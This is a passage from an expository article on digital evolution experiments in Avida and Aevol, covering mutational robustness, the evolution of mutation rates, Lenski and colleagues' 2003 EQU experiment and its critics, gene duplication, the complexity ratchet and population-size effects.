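The need for these higher mutation rates makes the effect harder to apply to viruses. RNA viruses mutate unusually fast, but usually at about one mutation per genome or lower. Comas and colleagues therefore doubted that real viruses reach the necessary rates. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that researchers later extended the Avida experiments to phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

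### How genomes become robust

Robustness can increase even when every working genome replicates at the same speed. Suppose only three genomes work, A, B and C, and that B is one mutation away from both A and C, which are more than one mutation apart. A large population eventually settles at about 29% A, 41% B and 29% C. B copies itself no faster than the others, but it becomes the most common because it has two working neighbors instead of one, so more of its mutants survive. Wilke and Adami credit Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues with the first general solution for neutral networks of this kind.

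Ofria and colleagues used a formula for the share of offspring that a population loses to harmful mutations:

1 − e^(−R × L × (1 − v))

R is the error rate per instruction, L is the genome length, and v is the share of mutations that are neutral. With an error rate of 1% and a genome of 100 instructions, a population loses about 55% of its offspring when v is 0.2 and 50% when v is 0.3. Adding idle code raises v but also lengthens the genome, so the loss stays the same.

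For that reason, it matters that Ofria and colleagues kept genome length fixed at 100 instructions when they tested the effect of mutation rate. They ran 100 populations at each of three rates, 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% per instruction. Populations with higher mutation rates evolved a larger share of neutral mutations. In all three groups, this share then slowly declined as organisms acquired code for more tasks, which left fewer positions free to vary.

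*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* describes another experiment that supports the link between mutation rate and robustness. Researchers evolved 180 lineages at three mutation rates and three population sizes, and kept the 62 organisms that could perform all four rewarded tasks. Higher mutation rates tended to produce more robust organisms, while population size had no direct effect.

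These results do not show what changes in the code, and Wilke and Adami admitted that they did not understand well what makes a digital genome robust. They thought that genomes of fixed length became more robust by rearranging their code, sometimes adding redundancy and sometimes giving up highly optimized functions.

Edlund and Adami (2004), in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, followed lines of descent in populations adapting to a high mutation rate. The average harm done by a single mutation fell, until in many cases up to 30% of mutations were neutral. Epistasis also changed. At first, two harmful mutations together tended to do less damage than the product of their separate effects, but later their effects became independent on average. Edlund and Adami concluded that vital parts of the genome had become less dependent on one another, often with some loss of replication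 speed.

The two changes can go together. For example, a program might perform two tasks, each of which doubles its speed. In the entangled version, both tasks depend on the same 20 instructions, while in the separated version each task has its own 12, which makes the program longer and slower to copy.

| Share of fitness left after | Entangled version | Separated version |
|---|---|---|
| One mutation | 25% | 50% |
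| Two mutations, predicted by multiplying | 6% | 25% |
| Two mutations, actual average | 25% | 37% |

Separating the tasks doubles the share of fitness left after a single mutation. It also brings the effect of two mutations closer to the prediction, because the second mutation now has about an even chance of hitting the task that still works, whereas in the entangled version the first mutation leaves nothing for the second to destroy.

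In the 1999 experiments, the researchers compared organisms selected for different jobs, and the complex ones were more robust but also had stronger interactions between mutations. Edlund and Adami instead followed lineages as they adapted to frequent mutation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their result suggests that evolved code is not inevitably entangled, because selection can favor keeping functions apart when mutations are frequent.

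### Doubled genomes

Avida's organisms also evolved an unplanned way to double their entire genomes. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction in Avida noticed that the evolved populations fell into two distinct groups by genome length. Genomes in one group were close to the ancestor's length of 50 instructions, while those in the other were about twice as long.

The cause was the loop that organisms use to copy themselves. The ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it was the last in the genome, and repeats the loop if not. In some lineages, a mutation added a second copy instruction, so the program checked for the end only after every two instructions. This made no difference when the genome had an even number of instructions, but when the number was odd, the program could miss the end.

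With 51 instructions, for example, the program copies the 50th and checks, then copies the 51st and the first before checking again. Because this check lands on the first instruction instead of the last, the program continues copying around the circular genome. On the second trip, it copies the 50th and 51st together, finds the end and stops after 102 instructions. The offspring has an even number of instructions, so the same loop copies its doubled genome correctly.

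When processor time rises in proportion to genome length, a doubled genome suffers little disadvantage from its size. The processor may never reach the second half, so that half may not work as a backup. The extra length can still serve as what Adami and colleagues call "blank tape," on which later mutations can record new information.

### Selection for low mutation rates

In the experiments on robustness, the researchers fixed the mutation rate, so organisms could not protect their offspring by copying more accurately. Ofria and colleagues had pointed out that more accurate copying would also reduce the loss of offspring but leave less variation for future adaptation. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested what happens when the mutation rate can evolve.

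The researchers first looked for the best fixed mutation rate. Populations of 3,600 organisms, each with 100 instructions, evolved for about 15,000 generations in a world where performing any of 77 tasks doubled an organism's speed. The researchers tried 15 rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, and ran 50 populations at each. Final fitness was highest at about 4.64 mutations per genome.

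They then let offspring inherit their parent's mutation rate, with a 50% chance of a small change at each birth. Some populations started at 10 mutations per genome and others at 0.001. Both groups ended far below the best fixed rate of 4.64, which those that started at 10 passed on the way down. Fitness typically rose by the equivalent of 48 doublings in populations held at the best rate, but by only about 15 in those that started at 10 and four in those that started at 0.001.

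Competitions between organisms that differed only in mutation rate showed why. Organisms that never mutated drove those with the best long-term rate to extinction within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Under the model from the flattest experiments, if half of all mutations are lethal, only about 10% of offspring with an average of 4.64 mutations escape a lethal one, so a rival that copies perfectly grows about ten times as fast. The benefits of mutation take longer to appear. Among the fixed rates, 4.64 did not take the lead until about generation 230.

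Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was also important. In Avida, reaching a better genome can require passing through worse ones, as it did in one lineage that evolved EQU. To test this, they replaced the usual genomes with strings of ten letters, each either A or B, and set fitness by the number of Bs. The environment switched between favoring A and favoring B every 300 generations, so populations always had something to adapt to. When fitness rose smoothly or had only a narrow valley, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. With wider valleys, mutation rates fell orders of magnitude below it.

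A wide valley lengthens the wait for a useful mutation, which gives low-mutation organisms an advantage in the meantime. In one set of 250 competitions across a valley, organisms with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over the population in 24. When the researchers started with one organism with the best rate already on the far side of the valley, the low-mutation organisms never took over. The process also reinforces itself, because a population that mutates less takes even longer to cross the next valley.

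In living organisms, copying genes accurately can itself reduce fitness, which may keep mutation rates higher than they would otherwise be. Clune and colleagues expect this effect to bring the rate close to the long-term best only by luck. They also think their results explain why, in evolutionary computing, letting programs evolve their own mutation rates had worked on toy problems but failed on harder ones. They suggest that a high fixed rate will often work better for complex problems, although engineers still have to find the right value for each problem.

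## The 2003 experiment on the origin of a complex function

The lineage that passed through a worse genome on its way to EQU comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami published in *Nature* in May 2003. It addressed a difficulty Darwin had recognized in explaining how an organ as complicated as the eye could evolve. He reasoned that such an organ could not appear all at once and must have evolved through many intermediate forms, some of which did a different job. Biologists have a lot of evidence for this view but can rarely give a complete history of any one organ, because the intermediate forms died out and left few fossils. In Avida, researchers can recover every ancestor. Lenski and colleagues chose a complex function that their starting organism could not perform and traced how its descendants acquired it.

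### How to build EQU

EQU compares two 32-bit numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 where they match and a 0 where they differ. An exhaustive search showed that it takes at least five NANDs, more than any other logical function of one or two inputs. One way to build it is to calculate XOR with four NANDs and then flip every bit with a fifth. The table shows these steps for two four-bit numbers, x = 1100 and y = 1010.

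| Step | Result | Function performed | Reward for that function |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = x NAND y | 0111 | NAND | 2 |
| q = x NAND p | 1011 | OR-NOT | 4 |
| r = y NAND p | 1101 | OR-NOT | none for a repeat |
| s = q NAND r | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| t = s NAND s | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

The numbers match in the first and last positions, so 1001 is correct. Along the way, the recipe produces three simpler functions that also earned rewards in the experiment. A program that output p, q, s and t would run 2 × 4 × 16 × 32 = 4,096 times as fast as one of the same length that output nothing useful.

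A working program needs more than five instructions, because it also has to read the inputs, move numbers between registers and output the result. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. They thought it was probably the shortest possible, but had no proof. A partly correct output earned no reward, and a random output would match all 32 bits only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

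Each run began with 3,600 copies of the 50-instruction ancestor and lasted about 15,900 generations, counted at the ancestor's rate of replication. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions.

### One line of descent

Lenski and colleagues examined one successful population in detail. They took the most common genome at the end of the run and traced its ancestors back to the start, counting a step each time an offspring differed from its parent. The line of descent had 344 steps over many thousands of generations, and EQU first appeared at step 111.

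| Effect on fitness | Steps 1 to 111 | Steps 112 to 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 45 | 62 |
| Neutral | 48 | 132 |
| Harmful | 18 | 39 |

The large number of beneficial steps is unsurprising, since the line of descent contains only the ancestors of the eventual winner. Of the 45 beneficial steps up to and including the one that produced EQU, 13 introduced a function that the parent lacked. In six of those 13, the organism lost a simpler function and gained a more complex one.

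The harmful steps are harder to explain. Fifteen of the first 18 lowered fitness by less than 3%, and they may have survived only because a helpful mutation soon arose in the same genome. Two others cut fitness by more than half. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation, in a distant part of the genome, repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, but its descendant performed EQU one step later.

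The mutation at step 110 might have been a lucky passenger, so Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first genome that performed EQU. The organism lost EQU, which means that the harmful mutation was necessary in that genome. Losing NAND had halved the organism's speed. The next mutation added EQU but destroyed AND, so it multiplied speed by 32 and divided it by 4. Counting only these rewards, the two mutations together made the organism

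1/2 × 32/4 = 4

times as fast as it had been before either of them.

The genome that first performed EQU had 60 instructions. Blanking them one at a time destroyed EQU in 35 cases. Twenty-two of those 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions that the organism still performed. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, and 26 of the other 27 had appeared in the line of descent before any organism in it performed EQU. The final mutation completed EQU by adding to instructions that had previously served other functions or none.

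The population kept EQU for the rest of the run, even though the function failed if it lost any one of 35 instructions. At a copying error rate of 0.25% per instruction, about 8% of offspring would lose EQU, not counting insertions and deletions. Those offspring would also lose a 32-fold speed bonus, and selection removed them.

### Fifty populations and three sets of rewards

The case-study population was one of 50 that evolved under identical conditions. EQU evolved in 23 of them, after between 51 and 721 steps. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, because the ancestor already contained three of the required instructions.

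In 19 of the 23 populations, the first organism with EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. These final mutations varied widely. Some replaced one instruction with another, and ten different instructions were used as replacements. Others inserted or deleted code, or duplicated a short stretch of it.

The parents could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and at least half could perform seven or more. But each of the eight was missing from at least one parent, so none was essential, not even XOR, on which the recipe above depends. Of the 23 final mutations, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function and 13 made copying less efficient. If EQU had not been rewarded, 20 of the 23 would have lowered fitness.

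The researchers created 36 other environments to test whether the rewards for simpler functions mattered. Eight withheld the reward for one simpler function, and 28 withheld the rewards for two. In another set of runs, only EQU earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
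| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

At least one population evolved EQU in each of the 36 environments that left one or two simpler functions unrewarded, so no single simpler function or pair of them was indispensable. EQU evolved in 34% of these populations, compared with 46% when every simpler function was rewarded, a difference Lenski and colleagues call only slight. The difference could be due to chance, but the comparison group had just 50 populations, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

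The complete failure in the last row cannot plausibly be due to chance. If the true success rate had still been 34%, the probability of 50 failures in a row would have been about one in a billion. These populations failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations faster. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

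A later experiment, reported in Nelson and Sanford (2011), *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, suggests what went wrong. It used 20 populations in which no function was rewarded. Seven of the nine functions still appeared by chance in most runs, but XOR and EQU never appeared. Even NOT, the most common, peaked at an average of less than 3% of the population. Mutation kept producing the simple functions, but without rewards, selection did not preserve them long enough to build on.

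Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one, two or all eight of the simpler functions, but did not test removing three to seven. Their results therefore show that some simpler functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but not how many.

### What knockout tests miss

Knockout tests on the 23 genomes that first performed EQU found between 17 and 43 necessary instructions per genome, with a median of 28. The count of 17 was too low because the tests missed some essential code that had backups in that genome.

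Suppose a function needs 20 instructions, and a genome contains two complete copies of them, either of which can perform it. If the test blanks an instruction in one copy, the other copy still works. The test restores that instruction before blanking the next, so the function is never lost.

| Code for the function | Instructions in use or in reserve | Instructions the test finds |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 20 | 20 |
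| One copy, with spares for three instructions | 23 | 17 |
| Two complete copies | 40 | 0 |

The genome in the middle row contains more code for the function than the one above it, yet appears to need less. This is how an evolved program can seem to beat a shorter handwritten one. Lenski and colleagues had reason to doubt the count of 17 because they could compare it with a 19-instruction program. A count of 28 that missed ten more instructions because they had backups would not have looked wrong, so they treat all the counts as minimums.

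Blanking instructions in pairs would reveal the two complete copies, because 400 of the 780 possible pairs take one instruction from each. It would not reveal three copies, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of instructions blanked at once. A genome of 60 instructions needs 60 tests of single instructions, 1,770 of pairs and 34,220 of triples. Thompson's approach of leaving each harmless change in place needs fewer tests, but it finds only one sufficient set of instructions and does not count the backups.

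Moreno (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity*, points out that single knockouts also miss instructions whose individual effects on fitness are too small to measure. He proposes three knockout procedures to estimate how many instructions of both types a genome contains. In early tests on simple model genomes, where he had set each site's effect himself, the estimates were close to the true values.

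The size of the error in Avida has been measured for one type of redundancy, duplicated code. In *Gene duplications potentiate adaptive evolution of complex traits*, Moreno, Haynes and colleagues (2025) inserted an extra copy of a random stretch of code into evolved genomes. When the insertion left fitness unchanged, they found an average of 6.8 fewer critical instructions with single knockouts than before. In genomes that could perform a function requiring four NANDs, the average drop was 9.2. The genomes had become harder to break, but using the knockout count as a measure of complexity would suggest that adding code had made them simpler.

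### How often a harmful step was necessary

In the case-study population, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Lenski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in all 23 populations that evolved EQU. The mutation immediately before EQU had been harmful in five of them. When the researchers reversed those five mutations in the genomes that first performed EQU, three genomes lost the function and two kept it. A harmful mutation at that step was therefore necessary in 3 of the 23 populations, including the case study. The test did not cover earlier harmful mutations.

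Later summaries are less exact. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that mutations reduced fitness by half "in two cases" and prepared the way for EQU, but both mutations belonged to the case-study line, and only the one at step 110 was necessary for EQU.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, found the harmful steps less surprising than they might seem. Suppose one mutation arises at a rate of μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s, and a second mutation, arising at a rate of μ₂, turns the pair into a strong advantage. The first mutation lasts for about 1/s generations before selection removes it, so such pairs should arise at a rate of roughly

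μ₁ × μ₂ / s

In the 2003 experiment, a given instruction changed into one particular other instruction about once in 10,000 copies. If the first of two such mutations halves fitness, the pair should occur at a rate of 0.0001 × 0.0001 / 0.5, or two in every 100 million births. A run contained about 57 million births, so any particular pair of this kind should occur about once per run, and there were many possible pairs. A mutation that halves fitness should have about two carriers before it disappears, which fits the case study, where exactly two organisms had the genome at step 110.

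If both mutation rates were a thousand times lower, the pair would be a million times rarer. Barton and Zuidema therefore consider this route unlikely in most living organisms, although they give some biological examples. Ribosomal RNA folds by pairing up its bases. A mutation in one base breaks the pair, and a later mutation in its partner can restore it. Avida's organisms also reproduced without sex, which kept the two mutations together. Lenski and colleagues note that this allows a combination to spread even if each mutation is harmful alone.

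Three cases out of 23 are not enough to show whether harmful mutations matter much over a long run. In *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, Arthur Covert (2010) tested this by preventing them. Covert first had Avida undo every harmful mutation at birth. This also lowered the total number of mutations, so in other runs the system kept drawing new mutations until it got one that was not merely harmful. Some versions allowed mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1%. In every version, the populations without harmful mutations ended up significantly less fit than the 50 ordinary populations.

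One of Covert's cases shows how a harmful mutation can help. A lineage had evolved a faster copying loop, which gave it a small advantage but made EQU difficult, or perhaps impossible, to reach. The mutation replaced that improvement, and EQU evolved soon afterwards.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues concluded that some harmful mutations had let populations cross fitness valleys that were otherwise impassable. In 50 populations that each evolved for 45,000 generations, Covert counted only 36 harmful mutations that later became part of a beneficial combination, of which 11 were necessary for the population's continued evolution. Nobody could have identified those 11 in advance, because their value depended on mutations that had not yet happened.

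### Did the rewards stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler ones that were also useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

Supporters of intelligent design, who argue that some biological systems are too complex to have evolved, criticized the experiment. *Evolving Complex Stuff*, a post by Richard Hoppe on the blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes and answers two of them. Michael Behe said there was "precious little real biology" in the project. William Dembski argued that the simulation assumed what it was meant to prove, that complex systems can be built from simpler ones that work.

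Hoppe replies to Dembski that the experiment tested whether mutation and selection could build a complex function from simpler ones, and compared the result with suitable controls. The result could have been negative, since more than half of the populations failed to evolve EQU even when every simpler function earned a reward.

The experiment also provides a counterexample to Behe's argument that irreducibly complex systems could not evolve by Darwinian means. He had defined such a system as one made of several interacting parts that stops working if it loses any one of them. The first EQU program to evolve in the case study had 35 instructions that met this definition. Redundancy makes the definition an odd guide to complexity, however, because a program with two complete copies of the same code would not qualify.

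Dembski's narrower point was that there was no evidence that real biochemical systems could be broken down into parts that are useful now or were useful in the past. The experiment cannot settle this, because Avida's designers decided which functions would be useful, while in nature that depends on the organism and its surroundings. Hoppe instead refers to biological research on blood clotting, the immune system and the bacterial flagellum. He adds that taking a finished system apart may not reveal its history, since evolution can discard the intermediate stages. The case study supports him, because the first organism to perform EQU could no longer perform NAND or AND, although its recent ancestors had performed both.

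### Were the rewards too large?

Nelson and Sanford accepted that Avida's organisms evolve complex functions, but objected to the size of the rewards, which multiply fitness by factors of 2 to 32. They note that biologists consider a fitness change of 1% to 10% large in living things. Disabling a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, usually leaves it alive and lowers its fitness by an average of 3% or less. In 30 runs with Avida's default rewards, average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations. *E. coli* in a laboratory experiment became about 48% fitter over the same number of generations.

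Nelson and Sanford then gave all nine functions the same reward and varied its size, running 20 populations at each setting. They counted a function as evolved if at least half of the population performed it at the end. With rewards of 7.5% or less, no function evolved. Populations that had already evolved functions under the default rewards lost them when the researchers cut the rewards to that level. At 25%, an average of 5.8 functions evolved, and they estimate that about half of the nine would evolve at 20%. They conclude that selection in Avida cannot act on small effects, and that the default settings have severely limited Avida's relevance to biology.

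The threshold depends partly on the mutation rate, because copying errors offset part of the reward. At the rate in Nelson and Sanford's runs, about 0.85% per instruction, about 92% of offspring inherit a ten-instruction function intact. A reward of 7.5% is then too small to preserve the function, since 1.075 × 0.92 is about 0.99, which is less than 1. At the lower rate in the 2003 experiment, about 0.45% per instruction, the product is 1.03 and the function could persist.

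Errors cannot be the whole explanation, because by the same calculation a function that needed only five instructions should have survived in Nelson and Sanford's runs too, and no such function did. Nelson and Sanford also blame noise, including chance in which organisms reproduce. They expect living organisms to face even more noise, but agree that the exact threshold will differ between systems.

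The experiment's data suggest that complexity did not depend on EQU's 32-fold reward. When every function only doubled fitness, average fitness still rose about 180-fold, or between seven and eight doublings, so most of the nine functions probably evolved in a typical run. Doubling is still a huge effect by biological standards, so this does not completely answer the objection.

The objection applies less to the most informative comparison in the 2003 experiment. In 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward. The bonus was the same 32-fold increase available to the other populations, yet none of the 50 evolved EQU. The large reward for the final function was not enough without smaller rewards for simpler ones. But the speed of evolution in Avida does not indicate how long a comparable feature would take to evolve in nature, where useful mutations usually have much smaller effects.

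### Duplicated code and complex functions

The 2003 experiment changed genomes mostly one instruction at a time. In nature, copying errors can also duplicate whole genes, and biologists have long suspected that this helps new functions evolve, because one copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. In *Gene Duplications Drive the Evolution of Complex Traits and Regulation* (2017), Lalejini, Wiser and Ofria added a similar error, called a slip mutation, to Avida. The system picks two random points in an offspring's genome and either repeats the stretch between them or deletes it, with equal probability.

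A duplication lengthens the genome, changes many instructions at once and repeats code that already works. To separate these effects, Lalejini and colleagues made four altered versions of the slip mutation. One inserted the copied instructions in a shuffled order, another inserted random instructions, a third inserted blanks and the last scattered random instructions throughout the genome. Exact duplicates helped evolution most, and shuffled duplicates also helped. The main benefit therefore came from repeating existing code, and the order of that code mattered too. Duplication also helped in environments that kept switching between rewarding and punishing each function, where organisms had to sense the current conditions and adjust what they did.

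Moreno and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a control for length. Some genomes with slip mutations grew from 100 instructions to more than 1,000, so the researchers also started populations without slip mutations from genomes of 1,000 instructions, mostly blanks. These populations evolved simple functions, which need up to three NANDs, at least as often as populations with duplication did, but duplication had a clear advantage for harder functions.

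| Function | With duplication | Long genomes without duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Four NANDs (NOR and XOR) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Five NANDs (EQU) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

In both duplication studies, all nine functions earned the same reward. EQU still evolved, so its evolution does not depend on rewards that rise with difficulty.

Moreno and colleagues followed individual instructions through each line of descent and found that duplication had helped in two ways. In 41 of the 174 steps that added a function, the duplication happened in the same step. More often, the benefit came later. Except for the simplest functions, the code for a new function was 1.2 to 1.6 times as likely to lie in previously duplicated stretches as expected by chance.

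There is little sign that duplicates also served as lasting backups. Although a fresh duplication made genomes harder to break, populations with duplication accumulated critical instructions at about the same rate as those with long genomes, but had more vestigial code, meaning instructions that had been critical in an ancestor but no longer were. Moreno and colleagues suggest that mutations degraded the spare copies, while selection acted against genomes with too many critical instructions.

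## Complexity that brings no benefit, 2013 to 2022

In Avida, complicated code spread because it brought rewards that simpler code could not. That leaves open whether complexity can increase without a reward. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, like Ray, attributed the rise of complexity to simple beginnings, from which even undirected change, a "drunkard's walk", will make some lineages more complex. Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon went further and proposed a "zero-force evolutionary law", under which diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, even without selection.

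In *The complexity ratchet*, Liard, Parsons and colleagues (2020) tested these ideas by giving digital organisms a task that a single gene could do. Most populations became complex anyway, and they almost never became simple again, although simple organisms were much fitter.

### Genes as triangles

The experiment used Aevol, a platform developed at the French research institute Inria. *In silico experimental evolution* (Batut, Parsons and colleagues, 2013) had proposed using Aevol to change one evolutionary condition at a time, because many conditions change together in living species.

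Aevol imitates the way cells read DNA. Each genome is a ring of two paired strands of 0s and 1s. The program looks for signals that mark the start and end of each gene and translates what lies between them into a protein. Genes can overlap, even on opposite strands, and large parts of the genome may lie outside any gene. Mutations flip single bits or insert or delete a few, while rearrangements duplicate, delete, move or invert long stretches.

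Each protein is a triangle on a line from 0 to 1, with a center, a half-width and a height. The sum of all the triangles is the organism's phenotype, meaning the traits its genome produces. Fitness rises towards a maximum of 1 as this sum approaches a target curve the experimenter drew.

Liard and colleagues used a target that was itself a triangle, centered at 0.5 with a half-width of 0.1 and a height of 0.5, so one gene could match it. They ran 300 populations of 1,024 organisms, 100 populations at each of three mutation rates, for 270,000 generations. Each run started from a random genome with at least one working gene. The researchers then traced the line of descent and examined the ancestor at generation 250,000.

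They called an organism simple if all its proteins had the same center and half-width, because such triangles add up to a single triangle. They also counted how many different centers, half-widths and heights an organism's proteins had, and called the total its functional complexity. One simple organism had two genes and scored 4, while a complex one had 12 genes and scored 24. They measured genomic complexity as the number of base pairs (positions on the paired strands) where a change would alter the phenotype.

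About 99% of the populations started simple, but 229 of the 300 ended up complex. The simple organisms had an average fitness of 0.99, and the complex ones averaged 0.42. Beslon, Liard and colleagues (2018) had already reported an average of 0.38 for the complex organisms in *In silico experimental evolution shows that complexity can rise*. An early description of the work gave the complex organisms' fitness as typically 10 to 100 times lower than that of the simple ones. The averages suggest a smaller gap of two to three times, but the complex organisms' fitness varied widely, and some were far below the average.

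Of the 236 lineages that were complex at generation 10,000, only eight had become simple by generation 250,000.

### Why the lineages did not turn back

A small example shows how an organism can get stuck. The target triangle is the exact sum of three narrower ones with half-widths of 0.05. One is in the center with a height of 0.5, and the others are at 0.45 and 0.55 with heights of 0.25. Suppose an organism acquires these three proteins one after another. The table gives its error, which is the area between its phenotype and the target as a percentage of the target's area. The ideal protein is a single triangle identical to the target.

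| Proteins so far | Error now | Error after adding the next narrow protein | Error after adding the ideal protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Center | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Center and left | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Center, left and right | 0% | – | 100% |

The ideal protein would solve the whole problem for an organism with no proteins. Once the organism has the central protein, adding the ideal one makes no difference, and later it does harm because the total overshoots the target. To return to the one-gene solution, the organism would first have to lose its narrow proteins, and each loss would increase the error.

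Evolved proteins rarely fit together this neatly. Each new protein tends to leave a more jagged remainder that no single triangle can match, so the next improvement usually comes from another gene. Liard and colleagues call this a complexity ratchet, after the device that turns in only one direction. Beslon, Liard and colleagues (2021), in *Of Evolution, Systems and Complexity*, attribute the ratchet to sign epistasis, in which the same mutation helps in one genome and harms in another.

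Selection therefore drove the complexity, even though it would have favored a simple organism in direct competition. Between generations 10,000 and 250,000, the complex lineages gained an average of 0.16 in fitness while their functional complexity rose. New genes could improve the organisms that acquired them, and complexity lacked a benefit only when compared with a simple solution that those organisms could no longer reach. To reach it, a complex organism in Aevol would usually have to lose several useful genes, whereas in the Avida lineage that evolved EQU, a single harmful mutation was enough to make a later improvement possible.

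An organism could improve its existing gene through small mutations, or duplicate a gene and let the copy change. Lineages often took one path or the other within the first 1,000 generations. To test the role of duplication, Liard and colleagues ran 100 populations without rearrangements and raised the rate of small mutations to keep the total number of mutations the same. Of these populations, 98 became simple, compared with 25 out of 100 in the original runs at the corresponding mutation rate.

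### Ruling out drift and robustness

If random change alone had produced the complexity, complex organisms should also have evolved without selection. Liard and colleagues took one typical complex organism and one typical simple one, started ten populations from each, and removed selection by giving every organism an equal chance to reproduce. After 10,000 generations, almost no complex organisms were left. In the populations that started simple, the proportion of complex organisms rose to as much as 20% and then fell to zero. Mutations had damaged the signals that mark genes, so the organisms lost genes faster than they gained them. This is strong evidence against the zero-force law as an explanation for complexity in Aevol.

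The researchers tested whether complex organisms had less obvious advantages, such as more reliable offspring. They generated ten million offspring from each ancestor and found that simple organisms more often passed on their fitness unchanged. At the lower mutation rates, a random mutation was about twice as likely to be harmless in a complex organism, but longer genomes also picked up more mutations, as in Avida. Nor were complex organisms consistently better at adapting when the researchers moved the target slightly.

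Beslon and colleagues also tried a bell-shaped target, which no finite number of triangles can match exactly. With this target, 298 of 300 populations became complex. Yet the final levels of complexity did not differ significantly from those in the simple environment, so an organism's complexity was a poor indicator of how demanding its environment had been.

A very high mutation rate could reverse the ratchet. Liard and colleagues raised the rate in the final populations by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, up to a maximum of one mutation of each type per 1,000 base pairs, and ran them for another 100,000 generations. At the maximum rate, 144 of 219 complex lineages became simple, compared with only 12 of 244 at lower rates. Frequent mutations limit how much information parents can pass on, so the organisms lost genes even when this lowered their fitness. Having fewer genes made the one-gene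 solution accessible again, and lineages that became simple gained an average of 0.69 in fitness.

The ratchet may be weaker in larger populations. Liard and colleagues expect more of these populations to become simple, because more lineages would compete in the early generations and the simple ones would be the fittest, but they did not test this. Aevol also lacks ecological interactions and, in this version, networks in which genes regulate one another.

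Evolved systems do sometimes become simpler when nothing prevents it. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, a 2017 study of evolved digital circuits, compared the first circuits that achieved a perfect score with those at the end of the same runs. The later circuits were more robust because they used fewer working gates. Unlike the complex organisms in Aevol, which could not easily lose genes, they could lose gates without lowering their score.

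### Small and large populations

Selection becomes less reliable in small populations, where chance has more influence on which organisms leave offspring. Biologists call this influence genetic drift. Under a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a new mutation that changes fitness by a fraction s in a population of N organisms will eventually spread to all of them with a probability of about

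(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a population of ten, a mutation that lowers fitness by 2% has an 8.3% chance of spreading to every member, close to the 10% chance for a neutral mutation. In a population of 100, its chance is 0.08%, compared with 1% for a neutral one. Small populations can therefore accumulate slightly harmful code that larger ones would remove, and later mutations may make some of that code useful.

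LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, tested this idea in Avida. They started from an ancestor of only 15 instructions, with no idle code, and let populations of 10 to 10,000 organisms evolve for 250,000 generations. They measured complexity as the number of logical tasks the fittest organism performed.

The smallest and largest populations both evolved genomes with a median length of about 35 instructions, while genomes in populations of intermediate size stayed shorter. Many of the insertions that spread in the small populations were slightly harmful, whereas usually only beneficial insertions spread in the largest. Beneficial insertions were rare, but a large population produces enough mutants that some will occur. Populations of ten evolved the ability to perform a median of four tasks. The median was one for populations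 of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero for the other sizes.

Small populations also had a high risk of extinction. As their genomes grew, they accumulated harmful mutations until no offspring could reproduce, and 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out. LaBar and Adami left these out of their averages, so the median of four tasks describes only the survivors. When they held the mutation rate per genome constant, so that longer genomes no longer had more mutations, no population died out. The median for populations of ten fell to two tasks but was still higher than for any other size, so leaving out the extinct populations can't explain the whole advantage of small populations.

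In another version, every inserted instruction was blank, so no insertion could help immediately. Populations of every size evolved longer genomes and performed more tasks than before, and the smallest and largest still did best. Evidently, large populations could also build on code that initially did nothing. However, only two of the 100 populations of ten programs survived.

The small populations lost their advantage when deletions were nine times as common as insertions. Many living organisms also have more deletions than insertions, to varying degrees. The median number of tasks evolved was then above zero only in the largest populations. As in Aevol, whether complexity evolved could depend on the kinds of mutation available.

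### Robustness to drift

Small populations also evolved genomes that were less vulnerable to drift. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017), LaBar and Adami evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 organisms and 100 populations of 10,000, then tested every possible single substitution in the most common genome in each population.

| | From small populations | From large populations |
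|---|---|---|
| Neutral mutations | 40% | 26% |
| Mutations that lower fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Average fitness after one mutation, relative to the parent | 0.612 | 0.611 |
| Fitness lost in 1,000 generations at a population size of 50 | 1% | 6% |

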